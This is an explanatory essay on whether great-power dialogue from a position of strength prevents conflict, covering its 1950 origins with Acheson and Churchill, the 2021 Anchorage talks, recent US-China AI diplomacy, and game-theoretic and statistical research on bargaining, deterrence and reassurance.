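# Dialogue between great powers from a position of strength: does it prevent conflict?

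## What the idea claims and where the phrase comes from

"Dialogue from a position of strength" is the foreign policy maxim that a state should keep talking to its rivals and be strong while it talks. Statesmen apply it mainly to great powers, the states strong enough to shape the security of the whole international system, such as the United States, China and the former Soviet Union. Dialogue here means repeated official or semi-official talks between rivals, whether or not they aim at a signed agreement. A state holds a position of strength when it has enough military, economic or technological power that the other side cannot expect to gain by using force or stalling.

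The idea is in use today. When Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, the news story *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi but says little* (2026) described both presidents as apparently betting that personal rapport and mutual interest could keep their countries' competition from turning into open conflict. Such a bet rests on up to three separate propositions, and evidence can bear on each.

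- **Talk lowers the chance of unwanted escalation.** Escalation is a rise in the scale or violence of a dispute, and sometimes neither side intends it. Before the September summit The Straits Times, in *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), listed among the open questions how to keep an accident from looking like an attack. If the proposition is true, rivals who talk should stumble into fewer crises, or climb out of them sooner, than similar rivals who do not.
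- **Strength makes talk work better.** The same conversation should go better for a strong state than for a weak one, and should be likelier to end in an agreement that lasts.
- **Talk yields gains that both sides want.** Enemies can share an interest in trade, in cheaper arsenals or in keeping dangerous weapons away from third parties, and may be unable to secure any of these without talking.

One of these claims can be true even if the others are false. A telephone line between two governments might stop an accident from turning into a war regardless of which country is stronger, and a trade agreement might enrich two countries that later fight anyway. Most of the disagreement is about strength, partly because people use the word to mean different things.

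### Acheson, Churchill and 1950

The phrase took hold in 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union's first atomic test. On 8 February Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, told reporters that the United States was trying to create "situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement", as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* (1950). When Harry Truman was asked about the hydrogen bomb the next day, he advised the questioner to read Acheson's statement, according to the press conference transcript at the Truman Library (1950).

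Acheson believed that Soviet leaders were realists who adjusted to facts, so an agreement with them was sound only if it recorded facts that already existed. His main example was Berlin. Love's *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (1950), a State Department summary of Acheson's speeches, recounts how the Soviets broke their agreements on Western rights in the city until the airlift made obstruction pointless. Acheson saw the same pattern in Greece and Turkey, where understandings came only after Soviet efforts to control them had failed. He thought the war had left weak places all over the world that tempted Moscow, and that no agreement about them would hold until somebody had made them strong. By strength he meant much more than weapons, and he counted the European Recovery Program (the Marshall Plan) alongside the arms programme.

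By March he had shortened the formula to "situations of strength", which appears in a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. In June he called such situations "the only basis on which lasting agreement with the Soviet Government is possible". The U.S. State Department reprints that statement in an *Editorial Note* to its diplomatic records.

Six days after Acheson's press conference, Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, told an election audience in Edinburgh that he wanted another talk with Stalin at the highest level. In the version at Papers Past, he said it was hard to see how "a parley at the summit" could make things worse. In the same speech, he praised American superiority in the atomic bomb as the surest guarantee of world peace.

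Churchill used the wording closest to the modern phrase on 14 December 1950, in a speech about China, whose armies had just driven United Nations forces back in Korea. He told the House of Commons that the Allies should steady the front and then, if a chance came, negotiate with the aggressors "from strength and not from weakness" (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 December 1950*). He admitted that, apart from the atomic bomb, his own side was in a very weak position and would stay there for several years.

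The Australian scholar Coral Bell wrote a book about the phrase, *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). In *Power and International Relations* (2014), Ball and Lee rank her among the foremost academic experts on international relations. The phrase had "haunted Western diplomacy since 1950", she wrote, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quoted. She thought it appealed to Americans because it blends two theories of diplomacy, a "liberal-optimist" one in which diplomacy is a process of compromise and reconciliation, and a "Machiavellian-pessimist" one in which it is war continued by other means. A politician who promises negotiation from strength can therefore please believers in either theory without saying whether the strength is meant to make concessions safe, as the optimists would have it, or unnecessary, as the pessimists would. Bell considered the blend a kind of political double-think, and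 she judged harshly what it did for the West between 1950 and 1960.

The ambiguity remains. In May 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the United States and China could discuss artificial intelligence because the United States was "in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He also doubted that the discussions would be the same if China were that far ahead.

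### Three readings of "strength"

In early 1950, Acheson's policy was to build strength first and negotiate later. That February, Time described it as placing the hope of peace in strength instead of negotiation. According to Love, Acheson was always ready to discuss any outstanding issue, but he was convinced that an American initiative at that moment would raise public hopes in vain and could succeed only through dangerous concessions. He also ruled out preventive war. He wanted strength to keep growing until the Soviets recognised it as a fact, and in a 1950 conversation in the U.S. State Department's records, he insisted that the West maintain it even after an agreement.

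This reading makes it hard to know when to stop building weapons and start talking. A Reuters dispatch in The Press, *Rejection by United States Said to Be Certain* (1950), predicted that Washington would turn down Churchill's proposed summit. It reported that American officials had found agreement with the Russians much harder to reach since the Russians acquired the atomic bomb, and apparently hoped that the hydrogen bomb would make them more cooperative. But a government in Moscow that also believed in strength first would have built its own hydrogen bomb for the same reason, and if each side waited to talk until it was ahead, at least one would always be waiting.

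In Edinburgh, Churchill called for both strength and talks, a position The Spectator defended in *Parley at the Summit* (1950). The magazine argued that a meeting with Stalin could not settle everything and would have to be part of a policy that also included Acheson's practical measures, but that the hydrogen bomb had made the attempt worth the risk. Churchill, back in office, took up the subject again in May 1953, two months after Stalin's death. According to a report in Papers Past, he wanted to do nothing that might check a favourable change of mood in the Kremlin, and to keep up defence to the limit of Western strength while he waited to see what happened. Time reported that he proposed immediate, private negotiations between East and West.

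Churchill never got his meeting with the Soviet leaders, so nobody can say how it would have gone. The one summit of his last premiership, at Bermuda in December 1953, brought together only the Western allies, according to the International Churchill Society. The US government and much of his own had little wish to negotiate with the Soviets, and the Soviet leaders also resisted a thaw.

**Strength as leverage** means using power to extract terms. Churchill is again the starkest example. In 1947 he told the Canadian leader William Mackenzie King that the United States should threaten to destroy Moscow and other Soviet cities with atomic bombs unless Stalin accepted a democratic settlement across Europe on Western terms. The International Churchill Society (2024) notes that he kept such thoughts private for fear that the Labour Party would call him a warmonger. He made a milder version of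 the argument in a December 1950 speech, calling the bomb's potential use "the only lever" that could win the West reasonable consideration in seeking a settlement.

One man held at least two of these views within a few years. Each view needs different evidence. Someone who argues for building strength before talking has to show that agreements followed a build-up and would not have come without it. Someone who wants to build strength and talk at the same time has to show that talking did not weaken the will to stay strong, which was a large part of Acheson's worry. The leverage view fails if the weaker side refuses the terms, or accepts them and then arms itself to escape them.

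Strength can also mean either security or superiority. Two states can both be strong enough that neither can gain by force or delay, but only one can be in the lead. Bessent's remark and Churchill's praise of the American bomb both concerned a lead. Evidence that secure states negotiate well would not show that a lead helps.

### How the phrase sounds across the table

Stalin's intelligence services had told him about the bomb in advance, and he did not think it was a decisive weapon. The historian Radchenko argues that it bothered him because it raised the United States above the Soviet Union in prestige and emboldened the Americans to conduct the postwar negotiations from a position of strength. Stalin saw this as an attempt to intimidate.

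A much better documented case is the Biden administration's first high-level meeting with Chinese officials, held in Anchorage, Alaska, on 18 and 19 March 2021. DW's *Is the US trying to turn China into a pariah?* reported that the White House announced beforehand that it was meeting them from a "position of strength". Washington also imposed new sanctions over Hong Kong a day before the Chinese delegation set out.

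In his opening remarks, Secretary of State Antony Blinken listed American concerns, including Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan and cyber attacks. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan added that the United States did not seek conflict but welcomed stiff competition. Neither used the phrase in these remarks. Yang Jiechi, China's senior diplomat, gave a long reply. After the Americans responded, he said through an interpreter that the United States "does not have the qualification" to speak to China from a position of strength (Blinken and Sullivan, *Joint Summit Remarks*, 2021). He added that it had not been qualified to do so even 20 or 30 years earlier, because this was no way to deal with the Chinese people.

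Thirty years earlier the United States had been far stronger than China by any measure, so Yang can hardly have been disputing which country was stronger. He objected to the posture and linked it to China's past suffering at the hands of foreign countries. *A position of strength or the principle of equality* (Yi, 2021), a commentary for Chinese readers of English, contrasts the phrase with equality between states in its title. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, saw the sanctions as a possible attempt to gain an advantage in the talks. He said that they reflected only "vulnerability and weakness inside the United States", which, if he meant it, means he took a display of strength as a sign of weakness.

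He may not have meant it, since the cameras were running and both delegations had audiences at home. According to the Juneau Empire's *US, China wrap up testy 1st face-to-face talks under Biden*, the State Department accused the Chinese side of breaking a two-minute limit on opening statements and of "grandstanding", then repeated that it was dealing with Beijing from a position of strength. Yet China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi Hold China-U.S. High-level Strategic Dialogue* (2021), called the two days of talks candid and constructive. By August 2024 Sullivan and Wang, who had faced each other in Anchorage, were jointly noting the importance of their "strategic channel of communication", according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). The phrase soured an opening session but did not stop the two governments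 from talking. It is harder to tell whether it made the talks less useful.

### Kinds of dialogue, and what dialogue is not

Summits are meetings of heads of government. They bring together the people who can decide, but they are rare, and their publicity creates the pressure for results that Acheson feared. Standing talks, such as the Sullivan-Wang channel, bring the same few officials together again and again, so that each learns how the other reasons. A hotline is a line of communication that two governments keep ready for emergencies, and it may carry nothing for years. (American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for concerns about AI in September 2026, as eNCA reported in *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).)

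Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track 2 talks involve only private experts, often retired officials or scientists. Because the experts don't speak for their governments, they can try out ideas that no minister could voice in public, but they cannot make promises on a government's behalf.

Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, told the Commons in the December 1950 debate that discussion across the table would always do more to clear up misunderstandings than formal messages. He was speaking of the United States, an ally. Rivals have reasons to mislead each other, and a government may open talks only to gain time while it prepares for war.

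Three other policies are often called dialogue: appeasement, deterrence and arms control. Appeasement means making concessions to satisfy a rival. Talks can end in concessions, but they need not, and Churchill did not think concessions were always wrong. He said in that same debate that appeasement from weakness was "futile and fatal", but that appeasement from strength might be the surest path to peace. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with too much harm. The rival must know about the threat and believe it, but two governments can deter each other for years while barely speaking. *Tools of Statecraft* (2008), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, draws the distinction by saying that diplomacy represents realities and military operations create them, which is close to Acheson's view that agreements register facts. Arms control is an agreed limit on weapons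 or their use. Talks may produce such a limit, like the common promise not to use the hydrogen bomb that The Spectator hoped for in 1950, but a dialogue can be worth having without one.

The claim is hard to test, partly because wars between great powers are rare. Since 1945 there has been at most one, between American and Chinese forces in Korea, and it counts only if China was already a great power in 1950. States also choose when to talk, which creates what statisticians call a selection effect. If leaders call a summit because a crisis has frightened them, talks will seem to go with danger. If they call one because relations have already improved, talks will seem to have caused a peace that would have come anyway. Strength raises the same problem, since states arm when they expect trouble. And because "strength" has no agreed measure, supporters of the idea can blame any failed negotiation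 on a lack of it.

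## Theory: how talking can prevent a war, and what strength adds

Acheson and Churchill disagreed about when to talk, but both expected strength to make Moscow easier to deal with. Political scientists have since tried to work out when a rival's strength should calm a state and when it should cause alarm. Robert Jervis, an American scholar of international relations, laid the groundwork in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) with two models of how wars start. In the spiral model, wars come from threats that frighten a rival that wanted only security. In the deterrence model, they come from concessions that persuade an aggressor it can demand more.

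### Opposite mistakes, opposite advice

Stephen Van Evera's handout for a course at MIT, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, breaks both models into steps. In the spiral model, one government punishes another to improve its behaviour. The punishment angers or frightens the target, which widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for its existing ones. The first government assumes that it was too lenient and punishes harder. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way. The model's remedy is conciliation.

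In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession in the hope of satisfying its rival. The rival concludes that its threats worked, so it threatens again and asks for more. By the time the government decides to stand firm, the rival no longer takes its warnings seriously and pushes too far. The remedy in this model is to refuse concessions from the start.

Van Evera gives three reasons why governments fail to notice that they are in a spiral. Leaders think well of themselves, believe circumstances forced their harsher acts on them, and assume the other side knows this. Schoolbooks and patriotic speeches leave out the wrongs a country has done to its neighbours, so a neighbour's grievance looks like malice. And governments expect others to give in to threats, although threats often provoke a backlash. A leader with these beliefs is likely to take a hostile reply for a bluff.

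Talk could correct some of these errors, since a rival can explain how an act looks from its side, but it probably can't correct all of them. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that an arms build-up can rationally provoke fear even when nobody is psychologically biased. A government that arms because it feels unsafe knows its own motive, but a rival who thinks that government was safe has reason to suspect something worse. Kydd also modelled the hawks' view in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, where arms races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and are uncertain about each other. Talk may reduce the uncertainty, but the conflict of interest will remain.

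Which model applies depends on the rival. Van Evera suggests asking whether it has large aims beyond the ones it declares. An aggressor usually knows it is one, assumes that everyone else knows too, and so takes any concession as a sign of weakness. But some aggressors don't see themselves as aggressors. Van Evera's example is the "neurotic Wilhelmine" state, named after the Germany of Kaiser Wilhelm II. Such a state forgets each act of aggression as soon as it is over, and appeasing it may be safer than threatening it.

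The legitimacy of a rival's claims raises the same difficulty. Giving in to an illegitimate claim sets a wide precedent, because the rival learns that it can get things it has no right to. But a rival that sincerely believes in such a claim will see refusal as an injustice, which makes standing firm more dangerous.

If a concession adds to a rival's strength, the rival can then take what it could not have taken before, and its aims may grow as a result. Strong states are also riskier to appease than weak ones, because they are more likely to conclude that their threats, rather than the justice of their case, won the concession.

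These questions are difficult to answer because it is very hard for outsiders to learn a government's hidden aims, and a wrong guess makes matters worse.

### What kind of strength

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that Jervis's two models leave out some important types of rival, above all the insecure state that is also "greedy", meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than security. Such a state is hard to deal with because threats make it feel less safe and concessions may encourage it to demand more. Leaving it insecure is also dangerous, because insecure states are less willing to compromise, use more confrontational tactics in crises, and have more reason to start a war before their position gets worse.

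A defender can ease this problem by choosing forces that block an attack but are of little use for launching one. Such forces deny a greedy rival what it wants without making it feel more threatened. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the key features of a cooperative policy, even when a state adopts it alone, without an arms control agreement.

Whether that option exists depends on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Glaser recounts in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that Jervis thought the dilemma's severity depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether offensive and defensive weapons look different. A state can be very strong without alarming others if defence is easier and its weapons are easy to recognise. If the same weapons serve both purposes, a rival has to guess whether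 the state means to attack.

Even a peaceful state may have good reasons to buy offensive weapons. It may need them to keep a promise to protect allies, to retake territory lost at the start of a war, or to deter an attack by threatening a counter-attack. It may also buy them as a bargaining chip, or because of domestic politics that have little to do with the rival. Glaser expects rivals to be most suspicious of offensive forces that a state does not need for its own protection.

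Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, analysed a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In this model, the states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has an intermediate one, so the harm doesn't rise steadily as the attacker's advantage grows. In that middle range, states must arm heavily to deter an attack, and the wars that do break out are larger, longer and more destructive.

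Randall Schweller, another scholar of international relations, objected that the security dilemma disappears once a greedy state is present. If one side wants conquest, its neighbours are right to fear it, and careful choices of weapon won't remove that fear. Glaser's idea of a state that is both insecure and greedy partly answers the objection, because such a state's insecurity can still be reduced. The models can't show how many real rivals are of this kind.

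### War as a failed bargain

Jervis's models explain how states become hostile, but not why hostile states fail to make a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war damages both sides, there should normally be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth an average of $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

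In the general version, state A wins a war against state B with probability *p*. The war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, both measured as fractions of the prize. Fighting is worth *p − a* to A, so A will accept any larger share. It is worth *1 − p − b* to B, so B will accept any deal that leaves A with less than *p + b*. The deals between *p − a* and *p + b* make up the bargaining range. As long as neither side likes risk for its own sake, the range has width *a + b*, so it exists whenever war costs anything at all.

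In this simple version of the theory, a state that improves its odds of winning a war shifts the range of acceptable deals in its own favour and can expect better terms. It doesn't widen that range, and a deal acceptable to both sides exists whether the state is strong or weak.

Fearon gives two main reasons why talks can fail to find a bargain that both sides prefer to war. The first is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. The second is the commitment problem, which is a state's inability to bind itself to keep a bargain once its power or incentives change. He also considered prizes that cannot be split, such as a throne with two claimants, but doubted that they explain much, since states can usually trade money or other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even if a prize is indivisible,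 both sides would do better to draw lots for it, at the same odds a war would give them, because they would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might refuse to honour the draw, so Powell counts this too as a commitment problem.

Private information can close the bargaining range. If each state in the $100 example felt sure of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. If they pooled what they knew, they could agree on each side's chances of winning, and both would gain by avoiding the war. But each also wants good terms, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or willingness to fight. A state may also want to hide its strength so that its enemy does not prepare for an attack it is planning.

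Japan and Russia were in this position on the eve of their war in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region, and most historians think it would have compromised if Russia had too. Japan could not just announce that its army was better than it looked. The Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. According to Fearon, the Tsar and his advisers saw war in Asia as a costly diversion, but they believed their military position was very strong and still refused real concessions.

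### When words are worth believing

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether true or false. Fearon added it to his model to see whether it could prevent a war. State B knows how much a war would hurt it, and A does not. B announces which interests it would fight for, and then A decides how much to demand. If A demanded less whenever B sounded determined, every B would sound determined, including the ones that would never fight, and A would learn nothing. In the equilibrium Fearon found, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet.

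He thought something like this happened in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the state secretary for foreign affairs had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A costly signal, an act that a state with other intentions would be unwilling to imitate, is harder to dismiss. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that a leader would suffer at home for breaking. The first four can also make a state stronger, or make it look stronger. They can persuade a rival that a government means what it says, but some do so by creating a real danger of war, which a bluffer would avoid. Mobilising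 troops to make a warning believable may therefore lead to war.

Most diplomats would not accept that ordinary diplomacy can do so little, and Fearon's result depends on the assumptions that the two states meet only once and that B always gains by sounding tough. If either assumption is changed, one state can learn something from what the other says.

Governments that meet repeatedly have a reputation to lose. Anne Sartori built a theory of diplomacy on this in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). The central point, as Zahedzadeh (2013) explains in *Is Talk Cheap in High Stake Trust Games?*, is that a bluff weakens a state's reputation for honesty and makes its later diplomacy less effective. A foreign minister who expects to need others' trust next year therefore has a reason not to bluff now. This is an argument for standing talks over occasional summits, provided each side can find out afterwards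 whether the other told the truth.

Words also carry information when both sides want the same outcome and only need to arrange it. Game theorists call one such situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but must each trust the other not to run off after a hare. Two states are in a stag hunt if neither would attack unless it expected the other to. Fearon doubts that states in this position would fight at all, since simple communication should resolve the problem. His model of crisis bargaining, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, doesn't apply there. Many practical messages between rivals serve a shared interest in this way. When a government gives notice of a missile test, for example, both sides usually want the notice to be understood correctly.

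He also cites the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, who showed that cheap talk can credibly convey a willingness to negotiate seriously, and that this affects the terms that follow. So a rival may learn something when the other side opens talks, even if the first meetings consist of familiar speeches.

Better information does not guarantee peace. Powell points out that in the standard models of private information, states that fully understood each other would never fight, and he thinks this gives a strange account of the 1930s. Britain was deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and made concessions while it tried to find out. As it learned more, it became surer that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". A more candid dialogue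 would have brought Britain to that conclusion sooner, which might have improved British policy without making war less likely.

Governments also seem to learn more from crises about a rival's resolve than about its power. If leaders reasoned as the models suggest, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes convince them that the rival is militarily stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this. Leaders often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, but they were much slower to change their estimates of who would win.

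### Promises that strength will undo

Two governments can understand each other perfectly and still fight if one of them is growing stronger. Fearon's model of preventive war shows why, and it is easier to follow when simplified with round numbers.

Suppose A is rising and B is declining. The issues between them are worth 100 now and 400 over the whole future, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. B would win a war with probability 0.4 if it fought now and 0.2 if it waited. Fighting reduces B's payoff by 10 in either case.

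If B fights now, it can expect 40 per cent of 500, minus 10, which is 190. To keep the peace, A has to offer B more than that. A can give up at most the whole 100 in the present. It can also promise a generous share of the future, but once it has grown stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise. By then B could expect only 20 per cent of 400, minus 10, from fighting, which is 70. If A sets the terms at that point, it will offer only 70. The best peace B can count on is therefore worth 170, which is less than it expects from war, so it attacks.

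| B's options | From the present | From the future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now, with a 0.4 chance of winning | 40 | 160 | 190 after the cost of 10 |
| Peace, with B's later chance falling to 0.2 | at most 100 | 70 | at most 170 |
| Peace, with an agreement that holds B's later chance at 0.3 | at most 100 | 110 | at most 210 |

The figure of 170 depends on A making the later offer. If B could name the terms instead, and A would also lose 10 by fighting, B could offer A only what it would get by fighting and keep 90. Peace would then be worth 190 to B, exactly as much as war, so more bargaining skill could at most make B indifferent between the two.

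Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. In this example, neither state is confused or lying. B knows that A would like to avoid the war, and it does not fear a later attack. Further assurances of A's good intentions, even sincere ones, would not help, because B fears what A will be able to demand.

An agreement that changes the balance itself can help. Suppose A accepts a limit on its forces that holds B's later chance of winning at 0.3. B's future fallback rises to 110 (30 per cent of 400, minus 10). Peace can then be worth up to 210 to B, while war is still worth 190. A gains as well, because it has to give B only a little over 80 now. It keeps almost 20 now and 290 later, a total of nearly 310, whereas a war now would bring it 300 before its own costs are deducted. With these numbers, any limit that keeps B's later chance above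 0.25 will work.

Arms talks can thus prevent a war between governments that already know each other's intentions, by making a promise enforceable, which goodwill could not do. But B must be able to check that A is keeping to the limit, and inspection can expose secrets that a state's security depends on.

*On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (Fuerst 2010) argues that rising states have strong incentives to reduce the commitment problem, and that scholars therefore overrate the danger of power shifts. In Fuerst's models, a rising state gains nothing by spending money merely to prove that it is sincere, but it can reduce the problem by making public promises that would be politically damaging to break or by taking steps that reduce its gain in power. Older diplomacy had a similar custom in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains.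 Fearon interprets this as a way of removing their motive for a preventive attack.

Powell found that, in several kinds of commitment problem, bargaining breaks down when power shifts faster than the gains from peace can make up for. A rising state can compensate its declining rival a little at a time if the shift is slow, but may be unable to offer enough if the shift is large and sudden. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to a race for artificial superintelligence, and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state achieves superintelligence.

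An advantage to striking first can also keep states from securing a peace they both prefer to war. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can believe the other's promise not to, and without a sheriff they may have no stable way to leave each other alone. A state that negotiates also gives its rival a chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has caused many wars. He thinks it more often narrows the range of workable bargains, which makes other problems harder to solve.

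The same problem arises when the disputed territory is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he might use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Van Evera's warning about concessions that add to a rival's power therefore applies even when the rival's aims are modest, because gaining power can lead it to demand more.

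### Earning trust with little to start from

Reassurance means convincing a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. Andrew Kydd developed the leading formal theory of reassurance in articles and a 2005 book. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out his model with simple payoffs. Each state is either a security seeker or an aggressor, and only the state itself knows which. Two security seekers that cooperate get 2 each. A security seeker that cooperates while the other side exploits it loses 1. If it exploits a cooperative rival, it gains 1, less than it would have gained by cooperating. If neither side cooperates, both get nothing. An aggressor always prefers to exploit.

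In this model, trust (*t*) is the probability that the other state is a security seeker. Cooperating is worth *2t − (1 − t)* to a security seeker, and holding back is worth *t*, so cooperation is the better choice when trust is above 0.5.

If trust starts at 0.4, cooperating is worth 0.2 and holding back is worth 0.4, so a sensible security seeker holds back. In this simple version of the security dilemma, two security seekers facing each other both hold back and get nothing, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

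Suppose that before this choice each state can send a signal, such as giving up a weapon useful mainly for conquest. Every security seeker sends it, and a quarter of aggressors copy it. Out of 100 possible rivals, all 40 security seekers signal, and so do 15 of the 60 aggressors. Trust in a rival that signals therefore rises to 40/55, or about 0.73, which is high enough to make cooperation worth the risk. A rival that doesn't signal must be an aggressor, because every security seeker signals.

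If the message is only a speech about peaceful intentions, all 60 aggressors will make it too, and trust will still be 40/100, or 0.4. With these numbers, a signal works as long as fewer than two-thirds of aggressors copy it. To discourage copying, sending the signal must hurt an aggressor more than it hurts a security seeker.

Yoder and Haynes list several acts that fit, including cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand, and investing in mainly defensive technology. If the first step puts too little at stake, aggressors will take it to set up a bigger betrayal later, but frightened security seekers won't take a step that risks too much. Kydd found that a suitable middle range always exists, however little trust there is at the start, though the first step has to be smaller where trust is lower. He used the theory to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions persuaded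 the West that Soviet aims had changed.

Offensive realists think this is far too hopeful. They argue that governments can almost never be confident of a rival's intentions and have to plan for the worst, so any gesture generous enough to be convincing would be too dangerous to make. Kydd's model shows that this doesn't follow for rational states, but it doesn't show that real leaders can find the right first step or will draw the right conclusion when a rival takes it. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test, signals helped much less than the model predicts.

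The model also suggests that talks achieve less if they never lead to action. Yoder and Haynes note that Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay used a model in which states could exchange only cheap talk, and reached conclusions close to those of the offensive realists. Dialogue builds trust mainly when it leads to steps that an aggressor would dislike, or makes such steps easier to notice and interpret.

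### What strength does to the bargain

The most basic use of strength is to make an attack unattractive. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare calls a threat capable if carrying it out would leave the challenger worse off than under the status quo. In his models, deterrence always fails without a capable threat and can fail even with one, for instance when the challenger is willing to fight and knows that the defender would sooner concede. Zagare complains that other theorists have paid too little attention to how satisfied the challenger is with the status quo. Deterrence grows stronger when arms make war look worse to a rival, or when talks about trade or borders make the existing peace worth more to it.

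Strength also makes concessions safer. In Kydd's model, the threshold of 0.5 came from the loss of 1 that a security seeker suffers when a rival takes advantage of it. If better defences halve that loss, cooperation pays whenever trust is above one-third, so a state with trust of 0.4 can take the risk without waiting for a signal. This is probably the best theoretical case for talking from strength, and it requires only that a state be secure enough to survive being taken advantage of, not that it have a lead over anyone.

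The rival may also interpret the same concession differently depending on the strength of the state that makes it. Van Evera's point about appeasing strong states suggests, conversely, that when a strong state yields something to a weak one, the weak state is less likely to think its threats forced the concession. Churchill's distinction between appeasement from weakness and from strength rests on a similar idea. But a concession reassures because an aggressor would lose by making it, and a state so strong that it risks nothing by conceding might do so whatever its intentions. A strong government may therefore need to give up something that matters to it.

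One side's strength becomes dangerous when it raises the other side's risk. Suppose that A's new weapons would let it do three times as much harm to B if B lowered its guard. B's potential loss rises from 1 to 3, and the trust it needs before cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The signal that raised trust to 0.73 is no longer enough. Because a build-up can make A more willing to cooperate but B less willing, it matters a great deal whether the forces are useful for attack.

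Some governments might want to cause that fear. Glaser mentions that a state that wants to change a rival's behaviour could deliberately make the rival less secure and then offer to remove the threat in return for compliance. This use of strength as leverage can work only if the rival believes that the threat will go away, and a state that has just shown how easily it can create such a threat may struggle to convince the rival of that.

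Strength can also tempt a government to put off a settlement. Russia was overconfident when it gave in to this temptation in 1904, but a state that judges its prospects correctly can face it too. With the odds in the preventive-war example, A can expect about 240 of the future's 400 if the issue is settled by present strength, and about 320 if it waits. Only the danger that B will attack gives A a reason to hurry. Fuerst finds that where the expected shift in power is small compared with the cost of a preventive attack, rising states see no need to reassure anyone and may even threaten force to get more.

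Staying strong costs money every year, which creates a motive for war. Powell observes that most models leave out the cost of maintaining the forces that deter an attack. When he includes it, a state may choose a war that could end the threat permanently over paying for deterrence indefinitely. Agreements that let both sides deter each other more cheaply would weaken that motive, so the case for arms talks doesn't depend entirely on trust.

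The weaker side is tempted to strike early when its chance of winning is about to fall. In the example, B attacks because its chance is 0.4 now and will soon be lower. A lopsided balance doesn't create this temptation by itself, because the terms of peace can reflect it. If B's chance had always been 0.2, war would have been worth only 90 to B, and A could easily have offered more.

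## Statistical studies of crises, deterrence and arms races

A government facing a hostile rival seldom knows whether Jervis's spiral model or his deterrence model fits its case, and neither model shows how often firmness or compromise has worked. Since the 1960s, political scientists have tried to find out by listing past crises, recording what each government did, and looking for behaviour associated with peace.

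Most of this work is about crises because they have dates and outcomes, which an uneventful year of talks between two governments lacks. As a result, we can learn more from it about how to talk when war is close than about whether to talk at all.

### Fifty-eight attempts to protect a third state

*Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) provides the most direct test. It covers 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 in which one state threatened another and a third, the defender, warned the attacker off. Political scientists call this extended immediate deterrence, "extended" because the defender is protecting another state and "immediate" because the attacker has already made a threat.

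Huth analysed the cases using probit, a method that estimates how much each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome when the others are held constant. His factors included measures of the military balance. The local balance compares the ground troops the attacker could get to the scene immediately with those of the defender and its protégé. The short-term balance adds each side's remaining standing forces and best-trained reserves.

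Two other factors describe how the defender behaved during the crisis, and they come closest to the idea of talking from strength. Huth classed each defender's diplomacy as bullying, conciliatory or "firm-but-flexible", which means refusing to give way under threat but leaving room for compromise. He classed its military response as tit-for-tat if it matched the attacker's preparations in proportion, rather than doing much more or much less. The analysis recorded firm-but-flexible diplomacy and tit-for-tat each as a yes or no.

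Both raised the chance of success, as did a favourable local or short-term balance. Overall industrial and military strength had no reliable effect, nor did nuclear weapons.

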